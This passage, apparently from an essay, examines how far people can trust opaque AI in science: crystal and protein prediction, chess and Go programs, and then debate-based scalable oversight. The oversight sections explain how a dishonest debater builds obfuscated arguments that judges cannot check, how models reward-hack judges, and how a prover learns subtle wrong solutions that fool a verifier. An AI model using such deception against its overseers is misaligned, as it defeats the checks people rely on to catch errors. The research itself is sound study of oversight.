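That would happen less than one time in 20, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any reasonably large number of clean checks, n, the limit is about 3/n.

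If 300 checks find no errors, the limit on the error rate is practically the same for 200 million entries as for one million, which makes sampling attractive when results arrive faster than people can read them. But a 1% error rate means 10,000 errors in a million entries and 2 million in 200 million. With 3,000 clean checks the limit falls to 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 errors in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad entry in a million, someone would have to check 950,000 of them.

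A chemist looking for something to make next could tolerate 10,000 errors, because a wrong entry leads to one failed experiment. Mathematicians could not accept errors in a library of theorems, since a single contradiction would let them prove anything.

The same arithmetic applies to Cheetham and Seshadri's ten entries. If fewer than 74% of the catalogue had recognisable relatives among known crystals, the chance of finding relatives for all ten would be below 5%. Ten entries are therefore enough to show that most of the catalogue resembles known crystals, but they provide very little information about rare exceptions. If 1% of the entries, or about 3,850, were strikingly new, a random ten would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

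### When a sample misleads

Random sampling can miss rare dangerous errors as easily as rare valuable finds. If 100 predictions in a million are wrong in a way that could hurt a patient, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 97% of the time. It makes more sense to focus on the predictions that matter most, such as the pocket that a company is about to design a drug for, than to spread the checks evenly.

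An average can also hide how a method performs on the cases a person cares about. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of GNoME's energies with a more accurate method and found that 84% of the two- and three-element crystals they had discovered still passed. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, broke down 139,541 of these recalculations by chemistry. The methods disagreed on about 13% overall, but on only 4.0% of one group of four-element metallic compounds and 30.7% of one group of four-element oxides. A laboratory that relied on the average when working on those oxides would expect less than half the true number of disagreements. Both methods are calculations, so these figures don't show how often either one disagrees with experiment.

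Results can differ even more between kinds of compound in experiments. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. GNoME's crystals also differ from those chemists have experience with. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to pick out the GNoME entries that people could probably make. Among those with four elements, 81% contained at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that people had made. A good record on crystals that people have made might not carry over to these GNoME entries.

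The arithmetic also assumes a random sample, which scientists seldom have. The structures that Terwilliger and colleagues tested came from proteins that other researchers had managed to crystallize, and 86% of the amino acids had confidence scores above 90. In human proteins only 36% do, and 42% score below 70. If the error rates in the table held everywhere, about 13% of the amino acids in the sample would be off by more than 2 Å, compared with roughly 42% in human proteins. The second figure is too high, because many low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape to predict. Users can identify these stretches by their confidence scores, which they could not do with a single error rate for the whole catalogue.

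Finally, 300 checks may amount to far fewer if the entries resemble each other. GNoME makes many of its candidates by swapping elements in a known crystal, and Aduru sorted the 139,541 recalculated candidates into 8,429 structural families. If the 300 checks fall into 30 families, and the members of each family are right or wrong together, the researcher has made only 30 independent checks. Her upper limit on the error rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

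### Trusting a process for its record

Computational reliabilism offers a record of tests, with all these qualifications, as a reason for trust. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the view for computer simulations, which are often epistemically opaque. They discuss four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. People can verify that the program calculates properly and validate its results against the world, vary its assumptions to see whether the results are robust, look at its past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge.

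AlphaFold does well by these standards, although nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction. Researchers have compared its predictions with many experimental structures, and DeepMind found that its confidence scores were as likely to be too low as too high. Whether a prediction is reliable enough depends on its score and what it is used for. When the score is high, the prediction is reliable enough for the general course of the chain, but not for every side chain.

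The case for trusting GNoME is weaker. Most entries passed the recalculations, which test robustness, but its track record includes 736 successes and no proper count of failures. Expert knowledge also counts partly against it. In 404 Media, Robert Palgrave of University College London cites H₂O₁₁ as a prediction that most high-school students could see looks wrong. On this evidence, a chemist can reasonably trust GNoME to suggest candidates, but not to predict that a given crystal will form.

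### Can people understand through a model they cannot see into?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that an opaque model can give people understanding. She thinks the usual obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to the disease, so the network can help them understand that relation. A network that claims to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces is equally opaque but has no comparable evidence behind it, so it is not likely to help anyone understand its subject.

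GNoME supports half of her argument. The physics calculation is its least opaque part, and chemists can explain exactly why it favours orderly crystals. But an energy calculated at absolute zero is only weakly linked to what comes out of a furnace. Understanding the method does not make up for that weakness, though it did help Cheetham and Seshadri to diagnose it.

AlphaFold partly supports the other half. Suppose a biologist confirms by experiment that AlphaFold has correctly predicted the pocket of an enzyme. She can then explain why a mutation that blocks the pocket stops the enzyme from working, and work out which other mutations would do the same. She understands something new about the enzyme without knowing how AlphaFold found its shape. But she still can't explain why the enzyme's chain folds into that shape, and she has to run AlphaFold again for a different chain. More evidence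 that the predictions are right would not change that. Opacity still matters when people want to understand the pattern that the model has learned.

Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction between goals. Ratti thinks scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it responds to the standards they accept (*tracking*) and at least one of them can explain how it arrived at its result (*tracing*). He answers Humphreys's fear that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science by arguing that people still choose the data, the goals and the measures of success, and that opacity harms some goals more than others. For example, cancer researchers can use an opaque model to sort tumours into types and compare those types with clinical and laboratory measurements, but they can't use it to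 explain how the cancer develops.

By these conditions, AlphaFold is hard to trace, but biologists can easily hold it to their standards by comparing its predictions with maps. GNoME's calculation is easier to trace, but its measure of success, a low calculated energy, is not the one chemists use. Ratti warns that scientists who rely on machine learning may gradually adopt the aims it serves best. That seems a real danger here, because DeepMind could count 381,000 stable crystals by computer but had no comparable way to count those that people could make.

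Chemists can reapply some of their own standards to predicted crystals. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained models on known crystals to predict disorder. Di Gianluca and colleagues used this work to estimate how likely the elements in each of their 34 targets were to mix. Their three new compounds all had estimates of 20% or less, while a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium that came out disordered had an estimate of 90%. Several compounds with estimates close to zero also failed to form, so a low estimate didn't guarantee success.

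## What chess players learned from machines they cannot follow

Chess players can look up the right answer for every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting kings and pawns, whereas chemists can test only a sample of the crystals that GNoME predicts. Endgame tablebases, which anyone can download, give the result of each of these positions if neither side makes a mistake and a measure of how far away a win is, but they contain no explanation of the result.

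### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase backward from the end of the game. The ending with White's king and queen against Black's lone king, for example, has about 40,000 different positions if rotations and mirror images count as one. The program first marks every position in which Black is already checkmated. It then marks every position in which White can checkmate on the next move.

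The next step covers positions where it is Black's turn. It is stricter because Black is lost only if every legal move leads to a position the program has already marked, while White needs only one winning move. For example, Black's king may be on the edge of the board, with White's king two squares in front of it and White's queen at the far end of the row between them. Black can move only one square left or right, and the queen gives mate either way. The program repeats these two steps until it finds nothing more to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

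A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so the program needs the tables for smaller endings before it can build the table for a larger one. Another program then checks that the entries agree with each other. If one entry gives mate in three half-moves, the best move must lead to an entry that gives mate in two half-moves.

People can follow this method and see why it doesn't miss anything, but its output is too large for anyone to read. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, and looking at one every second would take more than 13 million years. A 2012 set of these tables took up 140 terabytes, and a more compact set from 2018 takes up 18.4. Eight-piece tables would cover about 90 times as many positions, and nobody has finished them yet.

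### What grandmasters could learn from perfect play

The longest forced win with six pieces on the board takes 262 moves, and the longest with seven takes 549. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed, "but it's in Estonian". He decided that a grandmaster understands these wins no better than a beginner does.

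In one win of 200 moves, White doesn't move its pawn until move 119. Any player can explain why White would want to advance the pawn, since it becomes a queen if it reaches the far side, but not why this takes 118 moves of preparation. A grandmaster could use the tablebase to find out what happens if White plays something else at any point. She would learn that one alternative only draws and another wins more slowly, but she still might not see what White was trying to do. This is a problem for the view that understanding means knowing what depends on what, unless understanding also requires grasping the pattern as a whole.

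People can learn more from shorter wins. In the 1970s Ken Thompson built a table for the ending of queen against rook, which the queen can win in at most 31 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against it and failed to win within 50 moves. He studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move, at least 19 moves later than perfect play would have taken.

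The tables also corrected some general beliefs. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by using a particular defensive set-up. Players now know that the bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. When each side has a queen and a rook, the player to move wins about 68% of positions, and the first player to give check usually wins. The rule about giving check is easy to remember but sometimes wrong, and nobody could memorise the table that gives the correct result for every position. John Nunn, an English grandmaster, wrote three books that draw lessons from the tables.

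A verdict that is correct for perfect play can still mislead a player facing a human opponent. Rook and bishop against rook is generally a draw, but it is so hard to defend that the grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27.

The verdict also depends on the rules the program follows. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which means many positions listed as wins in the tablebases are draws in tournament play. In 1988 the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for six kinds of ending in which tablebases contained longer wins, but it dropped the exceptions in 1992. The international correspondence chess federation lets players claim a win from a tablebase however many moves it takes.

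### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so tablebases are no help for most of it. Players rely instead on programs that play better than any human but cannot prove that their moves are best. One of these, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many concepts familiar to human players can still be read out of the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

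Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, which gives every position a score when you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had also considered, and required that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers for the better and the worse line. If the better line read (5, 2, 1) at some step and the worse one (1, 2, 4), v = (1, 0, 0) would meet the condition, with scores of 5 and 1. When the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They then chose the v whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and makes it more likely that v stands for one idea instead of several.

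The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Many of the concepts they found were familiar or applied to only one position, so they filtered the results twice.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved more this way than by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

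For the second filter, they checked whether they could reconstruct a concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of people's, but a human player may still have thought of it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing. People can explain exactly why this odd detour matters, but Schut and colleagues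 admit that it is hard to say what the puzzle has in common with others that illustrate the same concept.

### How four grandmasters scored

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles of some kind. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

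| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published article prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in an earlier version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.)

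Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be luck, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the article suggests.

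It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. After a dozen surprising solutions, a player might simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They describe no comparison group of players, although they did compare their AI students with others trained on random positions. Researchers could do the same with people by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before giving them the final puzzles. If these players improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

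The paper calls the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. If the result holds up, it fits Avigad's idea of understanding as an ability, because the players applied what they had seen to new positions. They may still have been unable to explain it, and one of them called an idea "useful" but "not natural".

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data than this, but no experiment. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capturing any opposing stones they surround completely. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other programs stronger than any human soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

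Researchers used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate how much each move by a professional player reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. By this measure, professionals improved comparatively little over 66 years, then sharply after 2016. They also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, moves that created a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

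Players seem to have done more than memorise what the programs play. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but when Shin and colleagues left those moves out, the rest showed a similar improvement. The players also made better moves after an opponent had departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would have ended. And they improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games are already unique by move 21.

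This is good evidence that professionals did more than recite openings, but weaker evidence about what they did instead. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could be its second choice, or one the player remembers from another program. Players could also have copied general habits, such as where to play first in a corner, and applied them in new positions without knowing why they work. The data contain only moves, so they can't separate this kind of imitation from better judgement. No one randomly assigned professionals to study with AI, but it is hard to think of another change around 2016 that would explain such a sudden rise after decades of slow progress.

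### The hidden weakness of strong Go programs

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to judge the professionals, has a serious fault. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by exploiting weaknesses in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker slowly surrounds a large ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late.

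The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained even after KataGo had trained against the attack.

KataGo's years of wins had not exposed the fault because strong opponents rarely play this way, so its record covered mostly sensible games. Tablebases don't have this problem because they include every position with few enough pieces, including those no sensible player would reach.

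Winning alone doesn't show that KataGo's grasp of Go is sound. If a student won nearly all her games but repeatedly failed to notice that an opponent was surrounding a large group of her stones, her teacher would doubt that she understood how capture works. The same doubt applies to KataGo, but such failures don't show that the program has grasped nothing about Go. Human professionals also overlooked good moves for decades, and they played better once strong programs were available.

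The fault probably makes little difference to Shin and colleagues' results, because professionals seldom reach such positions against each other. It matters more for teaching. In the AlphaZero study, a grandmaster's answer to a puzzle counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a grandmaster would have scored a point for learning to repeat its mistake but not for recognizing and avoiding it.

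## Debate experiments with judges weaker than the systems they judge

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had to take its solutions as correct, because it plays better than they do. People who train AI systems by rewarding good answers can have the same difficulty. If they can't tell which answers are good, they may teach a system to give answers that only look good.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which addressed goals that take too much time or money for people to evaluate often. A person who needs a day to judge a summary of a book, for example, can't judge the thousands of summaries that a system writes during training. The survey adds that some work, such as complex code, is hard to judge however much time people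 have. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

No system was that capable in 2022, so Bowman and colleagues instead chose tasks that specialists could do but that neither ordinary people nor AI models could do unaided. People who discussed the tasks with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either did alone. The researchers could score the answers because specialists knew the right ones, but people need another way to catch wrong answers when no specialist knows the right one.

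### Checking an answer without repeating the work

For some calculations, people can check an answer with far less work than it takes to find it. Take two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The standard way to multiply them uses 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the product, or a billion in all. Suppose a machine delivers a table C and claims that it is the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test this. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write down a column r of zeros and ones. If C is correct, then

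A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a table by a single column takes only a million multiplications. The test does this three times, so it takes about three million.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the machine gives 51 instead of 50. If both coins come up 1, A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), and the mismatch exposes the error. The test finds the error in only two of the four possible outcomes, because when the second coin comes up 0, the column with the error is multiplied by 0.

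Each test has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong table, even if only one of its million entries is wrong. Once every coin except the one for a wrong entry's column has been tossed, the last coin decides whether the test includes that error in its row, so at most one of the coin's two outcomes can make the row come out right. Twenty tests with fresh coins therefore have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all missing a wrong table. They use 60 million multiplications, about 6% of what the full calculation takes. It doesn't matter how the machine produced C or whether it meant to deceive, as long as the checker tosses the coins after C has arrived.

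Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, let the checker ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would guess right twenty times in a row less than once in a million tries. If he gets twenty right, she has an excellent reason to believe him, although she still can't see any difference. By asking random questions of this kind, a checker with modest computing power can confirm some claims whose ordinary proofs would be far too long to read.

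The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. The rewriting spreads the effect of any error through the whole text, so every spot check has a good chance of finding it. An ordinary catalogue doesn't spread errors this way, so a list of a million predicted crystals could still contain 10,000 errors after 300 checks found none.

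All these methods need an exact specification, as a proof assistant does. Checking C relies on the exact definition of the product of A and B. Nobody has an exact definition of a fair summary of a book or a sensible plan for a drug trial, so people have to use their judgement.

### Two systems argue and a person decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to make it easier for people to judge AI systems' answers. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

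In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but she can understand both, and she doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination.

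Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They don't claim this is always true, and say researchers have to test it in each setting. They also compare debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but she can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end.

A debate can also settle a dispute about a very long calculation. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, which is one too many. Checking this directly would mean testing a million numbers. Instead, the judge asks Alice how many of the primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds of halving, she has to defend a claim about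 a single number, perhaps that 853,487 is prime. Bob replies that it is 907 × 941, which the judge can check with one multiplication.

If Alice's count had been right and she had answered honestly throughout, Bob would have ended up disputing a number that she had classified correctly. The same method works for any calculation of a million steps if each step has a definite result. Alice and Bob find which half contains their first disagreement, then which half of that half, and so on until the judge has to check only one step.

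Irving and colleagues describe the possible gain from debate in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can only check finished solutions can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, she could solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real AI systems are not perfect debaters and real judges are not algorithms.

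The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When two debaters chose the pixels to support different answers, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't invent, because if two systems disagree about a coin toss and nobody can see the coin, arguing can't show which of them is right.

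### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from locating the error like this. They and their colleagues ran debates between people, including many on physics questions. At first dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could question a copy of her opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued, and so couldn't adjust its story. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

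Their simplest example is a number of about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding any, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice falsely claims that it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which. If he picks one, Alice splits that range in two, and he has to guess again.

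Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest argument is so much simpler. Honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart in the physics debates. They describe how a debater can build a dishonest argument. He picks a smaller claim that would support his answer and that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for that claim, then repeats the process many times. By the end, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to make his answer seem well supported.

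Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, only one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. She has a 2% chance of finding the error. In the other 98% of cases, she sees 20 correct steps and an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere. She would see the same if the argument were sound and the opponent were lying.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search or strong enough to survive a few mistakes. Formal proofs avoid this problem because, by the PCP theorem, they can be rewritten to make a single error easy to find. Nobody knows how to do that for arguments in English, such as one about how an iceberg moves.

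The honest debater may be unable to write out her whole argument for the judge, or many judges, to go through. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can follow may be too long even for an AI system to produce, though the system's own reasoning is short. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because she relies on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks.

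### Letting the critic say "I'm not sure"

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, again divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the claim she chose, and a person judges the last claim. Alice scores points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and more points for larger errors.

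Alice can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

But Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument, by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. The method therefore works only if honest arguments are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

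Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. To remove that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If one random step is wrong in a mathematical proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence much better than long proofs, for which it works very badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove their mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest.

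If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one. They also assume that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question her argument raises. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, not in each debate.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him needs the right answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Researchers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Alice also has to divide her claim into only a few parts at a time, because going from two parts to ten multiplies the leading factor in the limit on Bob's computing by more than 80 million.

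The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. The acknowledgements also thank Lean, which had rejected earlier attempts at the proof that Irving did not yet fully understand.

### Does hearing both sides help?

These theorems assume debaters who play almost perfectly. In early experiments with human debaters, judges had to answer questions about stories they hadn't read, and one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then let the judge question the debaters between turns and let the debaters quote from the text. Human judges did better with these debates than with consultancy, the usual comparison in this research, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong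 answer.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models optimized only to be persuasive. Debate still helped both human judges and weaker models answer correctly. But these experiments used stories too, so the judges had less information than the debaters but were not necessarily less capable. They could have answered each question by reading the story, whereas someone who can't understand a proof gains little from reading it. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried tasks in which weak model judges had the same information as the stronger debaters. The results on those tasks were mixed.

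*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly explains why debate helps in some cases and not others. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Programs could check which solutions were right. Debate beat consultancy, which has no critic, in the three most capable of the five combinations of models. In these, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judges did much less checking when there was a critic, and debate made no difference.

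The same experiments showed no measurable benefit from letting the debaters reply to each other. A single criticism produced most of the gain, and it takes less work than a debate. This suggests that the critic was doing something more like an ordinary code review than what Irving and colleagues had imagined, which was a debate that narrows a long dispute down to one small step.

Replies did help a weaker judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train a model. Reward hacking means learning to win the judge's approval without doing the task properly. The researchers weakened the judge so that it couldn't solve the problems itself. Letting the first model answer its critic then raised this judge's accuracy almost to that of the standard judge without a reply. With the standard judge, the reply didn't help. In both set-ups the judge became less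 reliable at a similar rate as training went on, though the weaker judge started from a lower level.

The two systems can also try to settle their differences instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared this approach with debate, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the advisers worked towards agreement, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers think that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two sophisticated opponents. That is plausible, but working towards agreement gives up debate's main protection. If both advisers make the same mistake, or both benefit from the same wrong answer, neither has a reason to tell the judge.

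### Human judges and model judges

Debate may help human judges more than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but hearing a single adviser did not help. When groups of people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining language models' verdicts significantly improved their accuracy, even when more verdicts were added.

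Debate did help the human judges, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterward. Because people would never have time to judge every debate, Irving and colleagues originally proposed training models to predict human verdicts and judge most debates in their place. The result for models suggests this plan may not work, if weaker models don't learn from debates as people do. The coding and logic experiments are more encouraging, perhaps because a model can test a claim about code but may have no way to test a claim that contradicts its prior beliefs.

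*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges when the right answer is known, and concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a method for AI safety. Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. A system trained on human verdicts could learn which tricks work without being taught rhetoric.

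It is also unclear how long debate would keep helping as the debaters improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between players of unequal strength and measure the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points. They also model a chain of supervisors, in which people use a trusted model to oversee a stronger one and, if that succeeds, use the stronger one to oversee the next.

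At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of such oversight is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates are lower for stronger systems. These estimates come from a model fitted to the four games, and real oversight could go better or worse.

### Correct solutions that people can't follow

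A judge's task also depends on how the system writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this with school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model by rewarding only correct answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

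The researchers then gave each of 75 people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The main experiment produced 15,983 judgements on solutions from several stages of training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people were slower on the highly optimized solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized ones. Most of them could presumably have solved the problems themselves with a little more time.

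To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Training it had taken about a thousandth as much computing as training the large model, the prover. The prover sometimes had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes wrong ones that fooled it. They then trained a new verifier on the deceptive solutions as well, and repeated the process for several rounds.

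The wrong solutions became more subtle. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early deceptive solution got Shawna's age right but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to make Shawna 15, then correctly calculated 5 × 15 = 75, so someone checking only the arithmetic would not find the error.

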